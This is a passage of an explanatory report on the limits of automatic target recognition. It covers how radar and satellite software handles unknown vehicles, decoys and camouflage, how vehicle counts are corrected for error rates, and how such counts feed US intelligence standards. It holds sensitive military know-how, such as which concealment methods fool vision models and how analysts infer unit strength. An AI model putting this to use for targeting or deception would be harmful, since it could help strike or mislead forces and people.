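| Fishing | 1.5 m | 42.1% | 66.3% | 49.0% |
| Tanker | 1.5 m | 42.5% | 87.9% | 50.2% |
| Cargo | 20 m | 45.8% | 57.9% | 49.8% |
| Fishing | 20 m | 75.0% | 82.9% | 52.0% |
| Tanker | 20 m | 58.4% | 48.0% | 51.5% |

In three of the six cases, the softmax score did worse than guessing, because unknown ships tended to get higher scores than known ones. Distance did better in four cases, but its results ranged from 48% to 88%, and a user couldn't know in advance which to expect. These figures also overstate how well the methods would work in practice, since a user has to choose a model before seeing the results. Distance was much less useful for finding misclassified known ships, where it was often close to guessing.

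For vehicles, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, tested a similar method at US Navy and Air Force laboratories. They trained networks on simulated radar images of ten military vehicle types, with heavy noise added. The method compares each new image with the most similar training image, using the 256 numbers in the network's last hidden layer. They set the threshold so that it would flag about 1% of images like those in training. These are the ranges for four networks:

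| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise | 1.3–1.6% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, 13.5–17.5° | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, about 30° | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of small objects | 100% | – |
| Pure noise | 100% | – |

The method recognised photographs and noise perfectly, but an army is unlikely to confuse these with images of tanks. Every vehicle in the test belonged to a known type, so the experiment shows how the method reacts to unfamiliar conditions, not to new vehicles. The method flagged at least 48% of the noise-free simulated images, although the networks identified more than 90% of them correctly. At 30 degrees, the network with the most flags was also the most accurate, but that test had only 114 images. Rainey and colleagues conclude that the method is a poor guide to accuracy.

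Flagging was still of some use. On real images near the training angles, all four networks were less accurate on the flagged images than on the rest. With the best network, an analyst reviewing every flagged image would have checked 432 of 1,345, although the software had already identified 78% of those 432 correctly. Its accuracy was 91.7% on the remaining images, compared with 87.2% on the whole set.

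A third approach trains the software to reject unknown vehicles. In *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025) trained networks to recognise ten vehicle types, using a few other types labelled only as "confusers". Training strengthened the last hidden layer's response to the ten types and pushed its response to confusers towards zero, so a weak response meant "unknown". The test also included types the networks had never seen.

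The training images were mostly simulated. With 250 real images added and 25 networks combined, the AUROC was 95%, and the system correctly named 92% of vehicles from the ten known types when it didn't have to reject anything. Overall accuracy fell to between 74% and 76% when the test included unknown vehicles. With one of the two ways of combining the networks, much of the loss came from unknown vehicles that the system assigned to two of the known types, so a real report would overcount those two types. Without any real training images, the AUROC was only about 80%, and the combined networks correctly named barely a third of the known vehicles.

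Even an AUROC of 95% leaves many errors. If the scores for known and unknown vehicles followed normal distributions of equal width, a threshold that made the two error rates equal would wrongly reject 12% of known vehicles and accept 12% of unknown ones. In a wood with 30 known and 5 unknown vehicles, the software would label about eight "unknown", though nearly half of those would be in its library. The overall accuracy that Flynn and colleagues measured implies higher error rates.

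Setting the threshold is hard because testers need unknown vehicles to do it, and they don't have a truly new enemy vehicle to use. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) adds that a threshold becomes less accurate as the software encounters more new kinds of target.

Software can also express doubt by listing several possible vehicle types. Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio, in *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR*, produce sets of types that leave out the right one at an error rate the user chooses. An answer such as "T-72 or T-62" gives a commander more information than "T-72, 0.6". Guarantees about error rates generally assume that field images resemble those used for calibration, so they too can fail when the terrain or viewing angle is new.

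### Decoys and concealment

A decoy is an object designed to resemble a known class. Methods for answering "unknown" detect objects that differ from the library, so they can miss a good decoy. If it resembles a tank to the sensor, it can get a high softmax score and a short distance to known examples. Calibration doesn't help if the test contained no decoys, because the score then doesn't reflect how often a tank-like object is fake.

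Concealment, unlike a decoy, makes a real vehicle look less like others of its class, so the software misidentifies it, rejects it or never detects it. This can also happen unintentionally, as when the 1997 system labelled the T-72 "unknown" because of its fuel drums. A stricter threshold rejects more crude decoys but also more camouflaged tanks.

Both have long been used in war, and in Kosovo they made it harder to tell what NATO's air campaign had achieved. When NATO stopped bombing Yugoslav forces in June 1999, the US Defense Department estimated that the alliance had destroyed about 120 tanks. In September, General Wesley Clark, NATO's military commander, presented a review that listed 93 successful strikes on tanks. Investigators on the ground had found 26 wrecks, including self-propelled guns. In 2000, Newsweek reported that an unpublished US Air Force study had counted only 14 destroyed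 tanks.

Yugoslav forces used decoys, and NATO aircraft hit some of them, but the difference between 120 tanks and 14 is not a count of the decoys hit. Two pilots could report the same tank, a damaged tank could drive away, and the Yugoslav army could remove wrecks before the investigators arrived. The early figures also came largely from pilots' reports and cockpit video, not from recognition software. But software estimates are hard to check too. Even with investigators on the ground, the official and unofficial counts differed by a factor of several.

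In Ukraine, decoys have drawn fire away from scarce weapons. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that Ukraine had built wooden replicas of American HIMARS rocket launchers, and that Russia had fired at least ten cruise missiles at them after its drones spotted them. Russia has painted the outlines of aircraft on the ground at its air bases and laid tyres on the wings of real aircraft. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that the tyres made it hard for many computer vision models to identify an aircraft.

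### Which observations expose a decoy

A decoy has to look real in the images from every sensor that observes it. An aircraft painted on tarmac may look real in a photograph, but a radar image would show only the tarmac. Wood and fabric reflect radar waves differently from steel plate, although a builder who expects radar can allow for that. A thermal camera can show whether an engine has been running, but a real tank that has been parked for a day may be cold too.

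Viewing an object from several angles also helps, because one that resembles a tank from one side may not show the same bright points as a tank from the others. Additional polarisation channels can provide further clues.

Observing a vehicle repeatedly over days tests its behaviour rather than its appearance. Real tanks move, leave tracks and need fuel, so a "tank" that never moves, leaves tracks or refuels is suspicious. Comparing the phase of two radar images taken from nearly the same position can also reveal ground disturbed in the time between them.

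A different sensor helps more than another look with the same one, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that half of the tank-like objects in an area are decoys, and that the radar software reports 80% of real tanks and 70% of decoys as tanks. A "tank" report then raises the probability that an object is a real tank from 50% to only 53%. Suppose also that a thermal camera finds a warm engine in 60% of real tanks and 10% of decoys. If the two sensors' errors are independent, a warm engine raises the probability from 53% to 87%, and a cold one lowers it to 34%.

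Four more radar images from the same angle would probably repeat the first error. Software that treated the five reports as independent would calculate 66% even though the extra images added no new information.

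## From detections to a count of vehicles

A force estimate made by simply adding up the reports of each vehicle type can be badly wrong, even when the software names nearly every vehicle correctly. The count for a type is right only if the number of false reports happens to equal the number of missed vehicles, and this balance depends on what is on the ground.

### Twenty tanks among a thousand vehicles

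Suppose a valley holds 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them tanks, and the software detects every vehicle and nothing else. It correctly labels 90% of the tanks (its recall) and mislabels 3% of the other vehicles as tanks (its false-positive rate).

| | In the valley | Reported as tanks |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20 | 18 |
| Other vehicles | 980 | 29.4 |
| Total | 1,000 | 47.4 |

The software reports about 47 tanks, more than twice the true number, and only 38% of those reports are correct. It still classifies 97% of the vehicles correctly as either tanks or other vehicles.

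The count is wrong because of the base rate, the share of tanks among all the vehicles. Tanks are so rare in this valley that the 3% of other vehicles mistaken for tanks outnumber the 90% of tanks detected. If 500 of the 1,000 vehicles were tanks, the same software would report 465, which is 35 too few, and 97% of those reports would be right. The count would be correct with about 231 tanks, because the software would miss 23 of them and mistake 23 other vehicles for tanks.

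A poor recogniser can therefore count well. Damke and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs*, point out that accurate counting only requires the numbers of false positives and misses to be close, whereas accurate classification requires their total to be small. Their field, quantification, estimates how common each type is in a group without trying to classify each member correctly. Pollsters, ecologists and epidemiologists also need to estimate such proportions.

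### Correcting the total

If the error rates are known, simple algebra can correct the count. Let p be the true share of tanks, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. The share of vehicles that the software reports as tanks is then

q = r × p + f × (1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (r − f).

In the valley this is (0.0474 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.02, or 20 tanks. The formula is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. The correction changes only the total. It can't identify which 18 of the 47 reported tanks are real, so it doesn't help someone choose targets from the list.

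Chance also affects the result. If the software's errors are independent, the number of reported tanks has a standard deviation of 5.5, which becomes 6.3 after the correction divides it by 0.87. The error rates are themselves estimates. Suppose testers measured recall on 100 tanks and the false-positive rate on 200 other vehicles, and the software mistook six of the other vehicles for tanks. The true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. Including the uncertainty in the error rates raises the standard deviation to about 15 tanks, so the estimate is 20 tanks, with a range from 0 to about 50.

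The assumed false-positive rate matters most when tanks are rare. These are the corrected counts for the same 47 reports:

| Assumed false-positive rate | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected number of tanks | 42 | 31 | 20 | 9 | −3 |

A medical example has the same weakness. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) uses an East African survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The correction lowered the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty arose because the false-positive rate was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

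A negative count is impossible, so software can replace it with zero. But Edwards and colleagues note that impossible results may mean the error rates don't apply to the group under study. A report that shows only the zero leaves out this sign of a possible problem.

### When the error rates change

Suppose that another valley also holds 20 tanks and 980 other vehicles, but the true false-positive rate there is 6%. The software reports 18 + 58.8, or about 77 tanks. An analyst who still assumes 3% calculates the share of tanks as (0.0768 − 0.03) / 0.87, or about 5.4%, which is 54 of the 1,000 vehicles.

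The formula allows the share of tanks to change, but it assumes that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same. Either can change if new ground or a new viewing angle makes tanks or other vehicles look different to the software than they did in the test. The number of reports doesn't reveal such a change, because 54 tanks with a false-positive rate of 3% would also produce 77 reports.

The corrected count here is at least closer to the truth than the raw one, but correction doesn't always help. In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) trained classifiers to recognise positive product reviews, then changed the test reviews in controlled ways. The table gives the average error in the estimated share of positive reviews, in percentage points. SLD is a more elaborate correction that alternately adjusts the classifier's confidence scores and the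 estimated shares until they agree.

| Change between training and test | Plain count | Corrected count | SLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of positive reviews, by 50 points | 17 | 9 | 3 |
| Subject, from electronics to books | 11 | 15 | 20 |
| Subject, from books to electronics | 7 | 9 | 12 |

Both corrections improved the estimate a great deal when only the share of positive reviews changed, but they made it worse when only the subject changed, and SLD's estimate was the worst. The subject tests favour the plain count somewhat, because half the reviews were positive in both training and test. But no method that González and colleagues tried worked under every kind of change, and an army that sends software to a new valley should expect both the mix of vehicles and their appearance to change.

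An army can reduce the problem by remeasuring the false-positive rate with its own trucks on similar ground. This requires no enemy tanks, but the result will be misleading if the enemy's trucks look different.

### Many types at once

The false-positive rate can also double if the mix of vehicles changes, even when the ground and the radar stay the same. Suppose that the 980 other vehicles in the first valley are 140 troop carriers and 840 trucks, and that the software classifies 15% of carriers and 1% of trucks as tanks. It then produces 21 + 8.4 = 29.4 false positives, or 3% of the 980. If the second valley holds 350 carriers and 630 trucks, the same software produces 52.5 + 6.3 = 58.8 false positives, or 6%.

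A confusion matrix can correct for this because it lists the error rates for each type separately. Each column shows what happens to vehicles of one true type:

| Reported as | Tank | Troop carrier | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 90% | 15% | 1% |
| Troop carrier | 8% | 80% | 4% |
| Truck | 2% | 5% | 95% |

If C is this matrix and n is the list of true numbers, the expected list of reports is C × n. For the second valley it is 76.8 tanks, 306.8 carriers and 616.4 trucks. Multiplying the reports by the inverse matrix, C⁻¹, recovers the true numbers. For tanks, the calculation is

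1.130 × 76.8 − 0.212 × 306.8 − 0.003 × 616.4 ≈ 20.

It subtracts about a fifth of the reported carriers, because the more carriers there are in the valley, the more are mistaken for tanks. The two-type formula treated carriers and trucks as one type and gave 54.

The correction becomes unstable when the software can barely tell two types apart. Suppose that on a coarser image it labels 50% of tanks and 45% of carriers as tanks. For the 370 tracked vehicles in the second valley, the correction divides by 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.05, so each additional reported tank raises the estimate by 20 tanks. Chance alone moves the number of reported tanks by about ten in either direction, which moves the estimate by about 190. In González and colleagues' tests of changed shares, 46 of the simple correction's 100 worst results had a divisor below 0.05.

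Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, derived a limit on the squared error of such estimates. The limit grows with the inverse square of the matrix's smallest singular value, so halving that value quadruples the limit. The value is roughly the smallest factor by which the matrix can scale the difference between two mixes of vehicles. If the software can't distinguish two types at all, the value is zero and many different mixes would produce the same reports. The matrix also needs a column for every type in the area, because the inversion counts vehicles of any other type as known types.

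Damke and Hüllermeier search for the mix of vehicle types that best reproduces the reports, using only shares that are not negative and add up to 1. This prevents impossible results such as minus three tanks, but it can't separate types that the software can't distinguish. It is often better to merge those types and report one total, such as 370 tracked vehicles.

*A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (Schumacher, Strohmaier and Lemmerich, 2021) compared 24 methods on 40 datasets and found that no method was best in every case. Estimates were clearly worse with many types than with two. Methods that corrected one type at a time against all the rest also did worse than methods that handled all types together, which is consistent with the difference between 54 and 20 tanks in the second valley.

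### Errors with a shared cause

People often expect errors to average out over many vehicles. If software has a 10% chance of misidentifying each of 100 vehicles and the errors are independent, it makes ten errors on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. But errors often share a cause. The vehicles may be the same unfamiliar model of truck, stand on the same ground or carry the same nets. If any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance is

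n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

where n is the number of vehicles and p the error rate. With ρ = 0.2, the standard deviation rises from 3 to about 13.7. The 100 vehicles then average out errors no better than about five independent ones would.

A correlation of 0.2 would arise if the error rate were about 5.5% in nine scenes out of ten and 50% in the tenth. The average would still be ten errors per 100 vehicles, but most scenes would have five or six and one in ten would have about 50. More vehicles wouldn't solve this, because even with 10,000 the standard deviation would be over 13% of the total.

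Much weaker correlations also matter when there are many vehicles. Among the 980 other vehicles in the first valley, a correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation of the number of false tanks from 5.3 to 17.5. The range of 0 to 50 tanks is based on independent errors, so it may be much too narrow.

Shaya's tests with gaps in the reference library suggest how strongly radar recognition errors can cluster. With a gap of 30 degrees between the training and test angles, accuracy on the missing types ranged from 18.5% to 40.5% over 12 runs, depending mostly on which ten types were missing. With about 1,900 test images of those types per run, accuracy would have varied by only about one percentage point if the errors had been independent and equally likely for every type.

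### Vehicles counted twice or not at all

When an area is too large for one image, several are needed, and vehicles that appear where the images overlap can be counted twice. If the vehicles are parked, software can usually prevent this by comparing their positions. Ma and colleagues, whose SARChat benchmark tests counting in radar images, describe double counting as the main difficulty, particularly when several objects overlap. Vehicles can also be undercounted, because two standing close together can merge into one detection.

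Repeated passes are harder to combine because vehicles move between them. Suppose one image shows 20 tanks and another, an hour later, shows 18, of which 12 are in the same places as before. Even if every report is right and those 12 are the same tanks, the other six could be tanks that moved or new arrivals. There were therefore between 20 and 26 different tanks, not the 38 that adding the two counts would give. At 30 km/h, a new arrival could have come from up to 30 km away.

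Matching moving vehicles by position is difficult even over a few seconds. In *Vehicle Vectors and Traffic Patterns from Planet Imagery* (2024), Van Etten compared optical images from two kinds of satellite, taken between 0.05 and 3 seconds apart. At motorway speed, vehicles moved between 1 and 60 metres in that time, so Van Etten had to match them by eye. Radar makes matching harder because a vehicle's motion also shifts where it appears in the image. A tank that is driving in one image and parked in the next can appear to have moved hundreds of metres more or less than it did.

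Two images can also help estimate how many parked vehicles the software missed. Suppose it finds 15 tanks in the first image and 16 in the second, with 12 in both. The 16 include 80% of the tanks found in the first image. If they are also 80% of all the tanks present, there are 20 tanks. This assumes that misses in the two images are independent. If the same trees hide the same tanks both times, the estimate is too low.

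Estimating how many vehicles are on ground the radar can't see requires a separate assumption. If software counts 12 tanks in the visible 60% of a wood, dividing by 0.6 gives an estimate of 20 for the whole wood, but this is sound only if tanks are as common under the trees as in the open. Crews hide under trees on purpose, so 12 is better treated as a minimum, if all 12 detections are correct.

### Satellite counts checked against other counts

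Several studies have checked vehicle counts from satellite images, but the images were optical and showed civilian traffic. The table gives the number of vehicles reported for every 100 that people labelled by hand in the same images. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and a perfect system would score 1. The 0.3-metre results are from *Scalable Dynamic Origin-Destination Demand Estimation Enhanced by High-Resolution Satellite Imagery Data* (2025), a traffic study of Pittsburgh, and the others are from Van Etten.

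| Vehicles | Pixel size | Reported per 100 labelled | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks | 0.3 m | 96 | 0.32 |
| Cars | 0.3 m | 106 | 0.64 |
| Parked cars | 0.5 m | 103 | 0.39 |
| Moving cars | 0.5 m | 102 | 0.81 |
| Moving trucks | 3 m | 93 | 0.49 |
| Moving cars | 3 m | 85 | 0.28 |

The totals are much more accurate than the individual detections. In the Pittsburgh study, the software reported 1,127 trucks where people had labelled 1,177, but only 369 of those reports were correct. It made 758 false reports and missed 808 trucks, and these errors nearly cancelled out. If half the trucks had left and the number of false reports had stayed the same, the software would have reported about 940 trucks when there were 589, which is 60% too many.

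Van Etten's result for parked cars may look worse than it was. A detection was scored as correct only if it overlapped the labelled position enough, so a car found a couple of metres away could be scored as both a miss and a false report. That would lower the F1 score but not affect the count.

People who label images also miss things. Ma and colleagues found that their models sometimes detected real objects that nobody had labelled. Measurements on the ground are a more independent check than labels. *Predicting Regional Road Transport Emissions From Satellite Imagery* (2023) estimated 15-minute traffic counts from single images and compared them with counts from ten British roadside sites. The errors averaged 29% and ranged from 0.3% to 61%. At two sites on the M25 motorway in Havering, they were 0.3% and 51%, so a small error at one site was a poor guide to the error at another. Some of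 the error came from converting a snapshot into a 15-minute count, which required an estimate of the traffic's speed.

*Truck Traffic Monitoring with Satellite Images* (2019) used images from New York State and California to estimate average daily truck traffic over a year, with a range for each estimate. In about half the test cases, the ground measurement fell in or very near the middle half of the predicted values. This is roughly what a well-chosen range should achieve, but there were few cases. Most of the truck counts were too low even for the moment when the image was taken.

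Changes over time can be easier to measure than totals. If the number of tanks in the first valley rose from 20 to 40, the reports would rise from about 47 to 65, an increase of 18 compared with the true increase of 20. The false reports largely cancel out between the two dates, as long as the error rates and the other vehicles stay the same. Van Etten found a marked change in the number of moving vehicles in central Khartoum in mid-April 2023, when civil war broke out in Sudan. That count could be a useful sign of disruption even if the totals were wrong.

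### How to state a count

A count should come with a range, the error rates behind it and the conditions in which testers measured them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this in a study of scientific peer review. It used a language model to judge whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar, then used the Rogan–Gladen formula to correct the share of similar pairs for the model's errors. It reported the small test behind the error rates, in which the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. It also stated its assumption that these rates held for all 65,704 pairs.

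To calculate the range, the study drew random samples of whole papers instead of single pairs, because pairs from the same paper may have something in common. It did this 10,000 times, varying the two error rates each time. For vehicles, the equivalent is to sample whole scenes or columns, which accounts for some of the errors with a shared cause but not for conditions that none of the scenes contain.

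For the first valley, a short statement that doesn't yet allow for shared causes could read:

> The best estimate is 20 tanks, with a range of 0 to 50, among about 1,000 vehicles visible to the radar at 02:40. The software labelled 47 vehicles as tanks. The estimate assumes that it correctly labels 90% of tanks and mislabels 3% of other vehicles as tanks. Testers measured these rates on 100 tanks and 200 other vehicles on open grass, at a depression angle of 45 degrees. Nobody has measured them in this valley. If the software mislabels 5% of other vehicles here, the best estimate is zero. The range assumes that errors are independent. The count excludes vehicles under trees.

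## From a count of vehicles to a judgement about a force

A count of 20 tanks in a valley supports only the claim that 20 tanks are there. Commanders usually also want to know which unit owns them, whether it can fight and whether it is about to attack. Each of these judgements needs evidence that the count doesn't contain:

| Claim | What a radar image can contribute | What else an analyst needs |
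|---|---|---|
| Vehicles are present | Their number and positions, and the time | Error rates for similar conditions, a second sensor to rule out decoys |
| A unit is present | Spacing, grouping, other vehicle types nearby | Organisation tables, intercepted radio traffic, the unit's known bases |
| The unit can fight | Fuel and ammunition trucks, fresh tracks | Reports on crews, training, repairs and stocks |
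| The unit is about to act | Departures from barracks, new bridges, changes since the last image | Intercepted orders, human sources, the political situation |

A force's fighting ability is hard to judge from overhead images. Russia kept thousands of old tanks in open-air depots, and a tank without an engine gives much the same radar echo as one that can drive. New tracks in a later image show that some of the vehicles run, but not whether they have crews or ammunition.

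A force's intention is even harder to judge. In spring 2021 Russia massed around 100,000 troops near Ukraine and then withdrew many of them. It massed forces there again the following winter and invaded in February 2022. Both times, satellite images showed rows of military vehicles in fields. In the last weeks before the invasion, they also showed field hospitals and a pontoon bridge close to the border, which made an attack more plausible, though large exercises can include both.

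### Organisation tables

Armies build their units to standard patterns. An organisation table lists how many vehicles of each type a company, battalion or regiment should have, and analysts work backwards from the vehicles they find to a unit that would own them. These are the usual numbers of tanks at full strength:

| Unit | Tanks |
|---|---|
| Russian tank company | 10 |
| US tank company | 14 |
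| Russian tank battalion with three companies | 31 |
| Russian tank battalion with four companies | 41 |
| Russian tank regiment with three battalions | about 94 |

Both valleys in the earlier counting example held 20 tanks, but in the second an outdated false-positive rate gave a corrected count of 54. Twenty tanks could be two full Russian companies, or a three-company battalion at about two thirds strength. Fifty-four are too many for any one battalion, so an analyst would look for two battalions, or a regiment at a little under 60% strength.

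Naming a regiment adds 34 tanks to the estimate, and also implies artillery, air defence and supply units, and a headquarters that can direct an attack. An order-of-battle entry for a "tank regiment" implies about 94 tanks where there are 20, and whoever writes the next estimate may start from that entry instead of the image.

The table can also help an analyst catch the mistake. A Russian tank regiment normally has a battalion of about 18 howitzers, so an analyst who finds none should doubt either the count or the identification of the unit. But the guns could be under the trees, and the regiment could have lost 40 of its tanks in earlier fighting, so a low count can't rule out a larger unit. The range of 0 to 50 tanks for the first valley covers everything from no unit to more than a full battalion, so an analyst can't identify the unit from that count alone.

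Inference is easier at a permanent base because an analyst may already know which unit is stationed there. Much of this knowledge is now public. *How Online Maps Lay Bare the US Military Bases Targeted by Iran* (Vandermeersch, 2026) describes how online maps reveal potentially sensitive details of US bases in the Middle East. Commercial firms can also develop the software. *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the firm later sold a satellite to Iran, which used it to target US bases in Saudi Arabia and Jordan. A commander deciding where to send a brigade needs all four claims, but the claim that a vehicle is present may be enough for an attacker who wants to hit a parked aircraft and needs only its position.

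### Signature equipment

When counts are ambiguous, analysts look for signature equipment, meaning a vehicle type that only one kind of unit normally has. Air-defence vehicles are especially useful because armies give longer-range missiles to higher headquarters. In the Russian army, a regiment may have Strela-10 launchers, which have a range of about 5 km. Buk launchers, which reach tens of kilometres, generally belong to brigades that report to an army headquarters, several levels above a tank battalion.

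If software labels one tracked vehicle in the valley a "Buk", the assessment can change. The tanks may look like part of an army's main effort, because its headquarters appears to be protecting them. Aircrews would plan routes around the missiles, and analysts would look for the radar and command vehicles that accompany them.

How much a single report of a launcher should count depends on how many other vehicles the software examined. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a valley contains one Buk launcher, and otherwise it contains none. The software recognises 80% of launchers and mislabels one in 1,000 other vehicles as a launcher. If the valley holds 1,000 other vehicles and no launcher, the software will produce exactly one launcher report about 37% of the time. If a launcher is there, the chance of exactly one report is also about 37%, because the software may recognise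 the launcher and mislabel nothing else, or miss it and mislabel one other vehicle. A single report therefore leaves the probability at 20%.

In a wood with only 30 other vehicles, the same single report would raise the probability from 20% to 87%. In the large valley, four reports would raise it to about 84% if the analyst's 20% referred to a battery with four launchers. Both results assume independent errors.

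### When the image shows nothing

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that ten vehicles are in a wood, and that the radar would show each of them with a probability of 0.1. The image shows none. If the vehicles are visible or hidden independently of one another, the probability of seeing none of the ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If the wood is empty and there are no false alarms, the analyst is certain to see none. The probability that the vehicles are there is now

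0.3 × 0.35 / (0.3 × 0.35 + 0.7) ≈ 0.13.

The empty image has more than halved it. But vehicles in a wood tend to hide together, because one commander picks the spot and orders the nets. Suppose all ten are hidden four times in five, and otherwise each is visible half the time. Each vehicle is still visible with a probability of 0.1 overall, but the probability of seeing none of the ten is now 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.80. This gives

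0.3 × 0.80 / (0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7) ≈ 0.26,

so the image has told the analyst very little.

A second empty image makes the difference larger. With independent visibility, the probability falls to just under 5%. If the vehicles are hidden together and stay where they are, it remains at about 26% however many images the satellite takes from the same angle. An analyst who treats ten empty images as ten independent searches will become almost certain, without good reason, that the wood is empty.

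These figures also assume that the software finds every visible vehicle. If it finds 80% of them, the independent case gives 16% instead of 13%. Recall can be far lower under unfamiliar conditions. In *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) tested a network on a kind of signature equipment, the radars and missile launchers of US Aegis destroyers. They trained it on a Chinese dataset of 608 photographs and optical satellite images of warships, which had been published online, probably by accident. On a measure that combines recall and precision, the network scored 0.926 on the dataset's own test images but 0.34 on simulated views from nearly overhead, like those from a satellite. In the simulated views, precision was 92% but recall was only 18%.

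A detection from this network is therefore useful, but the lack of one is very weak evidence that nothing is there. The labels cover two radars and two groups of launchers per destroyer. If the network misses each independently 82% of the time, it finds none of the four on 45% of destroyers. A shared cause of misses, such as the viewing angle, would make that figure higher.

People read too much into "nothing detected" partly because a map without symbols looks the same whether the software searched open grass or a closed forest canopy. The map also leaves out moving vehicles and any that the software rejected as clutter. A better report would be "no vehicles detected in the 40% of the area visible to the radar", followed by the share of vehicles the software finds on such ground. On an airfield where every vehicle would be in plain view, "nothing detected" can be strong evidence that no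 vehicles are there.

### The missile gap

American estimates of Soviet missiles around 1960 tested this reasoning in practice, with photographs instead of radar. After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik in 1957, a US estimate projected that it could have 500 such missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the supposed Soviet lead, known as the missile gap. The official estimate was still 50 to 100 launchers in June 1961, but it fell to 10 to 25 by September, after Corona satellites had photographed much of the territory where launchers might be. The true number was probably about six at most.

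The satellites could correct the estimate because the first Soviet missile was hard to hide. It was so large that crews had to move it by rail, so analysts knew where to look, and a clear photograph would probably have shown any launch site there. A clear photograph of a stretch of railway that showed no launch site was therefore good evidence that none was there, unlike an image of a wood that shows no tanks.

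Before that, analysts had little imagery. American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union when their flights over it ended in May 1960, after Soviet forces shot one down. For the rest, analysts relied on assumptions about how many missiles Soviet factories could build and how many Soviet leaders wanted, and those leaders' boasts supported high numbers. The US Air Force thought there were more launchers than the official estimate and the Navy thought there were far fewer, although they had much the same photographs. They disagreed mostly because they made different assumptions about the places nobody had seen. Even the September range was too high, because clouds and gaps in coverage still hid areas where analysts could assume there were launchers that didn't exist.

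An analyst who expects a regiment of 94 tanks and sees 20 in the clearings of a wood can likewise assume that the other 74 are under the trees, and no radar image of the wood will show otherwise.

### What US standards require

The United States has rules for how intelligence reports should deal with such gaps. Congress demanded them in 2004, after a faulty estimate of Iraq's weapons (McMahon, 2024, *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, published them in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive does not explicitly cover technology, so how it applies to machine-generated intelligence is partly a matter of interpretation.

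For likelihood, the directive fixes the meaning of seven terms, with a synonym for each. Earlier examples fit them as follows:

| Term | Probability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Vehicles in the wood after two empty images, if hidden independently (just under 5%) |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | The same after one empty image (13%) |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | The same, if hidden together (26%) |
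| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | A radar report of a tank where half of tank-like objects are decoys (53%) |
| Likely | 55–80% | A vehicle named by Lee and Kim's overconfident network (76%) |
| Very likely | 80–95% | The battery after four launcher reports (84%) |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | A vehicle named by a modern network in the standard MSTAR test (99%) |

Software can easily translate its score into one of these terms, turning "T-72, 0.97" into "almost certainly a T-72", but the term is only as reliable as the score's calibration. In the first valley, only 38% of the tank reports were correct, so without further evidence the right term for any one of them is "unlikely".

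In the directive, confidence describes how good the basis for a judgement is, including the quantity and quality of the sources and the analyst's understanding of the topic. A product must not combine a confidence level with a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The recognition system's confidence score of 0.97 is at best a likelihood, but a reader who knows the directive could mistake it for a statement about the evidence.

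Software could report something closer to confidence in this sense, such as the gap between the image's angle and the nearest angle in the reference library, or whether testers had tried the software on similar ground. But nobody could say exactly which confidence level the result should get. In a paper with information up to April 2019, the National Intelligence University (2024) found that the directive had never defined confidence levels, that agencies disagreed on the criteria, and that most products seemed to default to "moderate". The paper's example of a nonsensical statement is an invented forecast of an invasion that pairs "almost certainly" with "low confidence". A score of 0.97 on ground where nobody has tested the software has the same fault. It would be sensible to lower the score, since a weak basis can't support near-certainty.

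Software can do best at sourcing. A companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires a numbered endnote wherever a judgement, an estimate or a confidence level depends on a source. A program can attach the image's identifier, time and viewing angle to every vehicle it counts, which few analysts would have the patience to do. But Directive 203 also requires a description of the quality of sources and methods, including possible deception. For recognition software, that means test results and test conditions, which suppliers have mostly not published. Federal News Network reports that newer US standards cover how to cite the output of classification models. These standards help only if analysts know that a model was involved, and McMahon points out that they may not, because software often processes the material before it reaches them.

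Products must also separate information from assumptions and judgements. McMahon gives the example of a surveillance report, in which "drove through red lights and the wrong way down a one-way street" is information and "drove evasively" is a judgement. For a radar image, the information would be twelve groups of bright points, each about 7 metres long, beside a track. "T-72" is a judgement, and "tank company" is another judgement based on it, so software that prints only these names doesn't separate judgement from information. It could also print the measurements, provided they were taken from the image and not from the known dimensions of the type it named.

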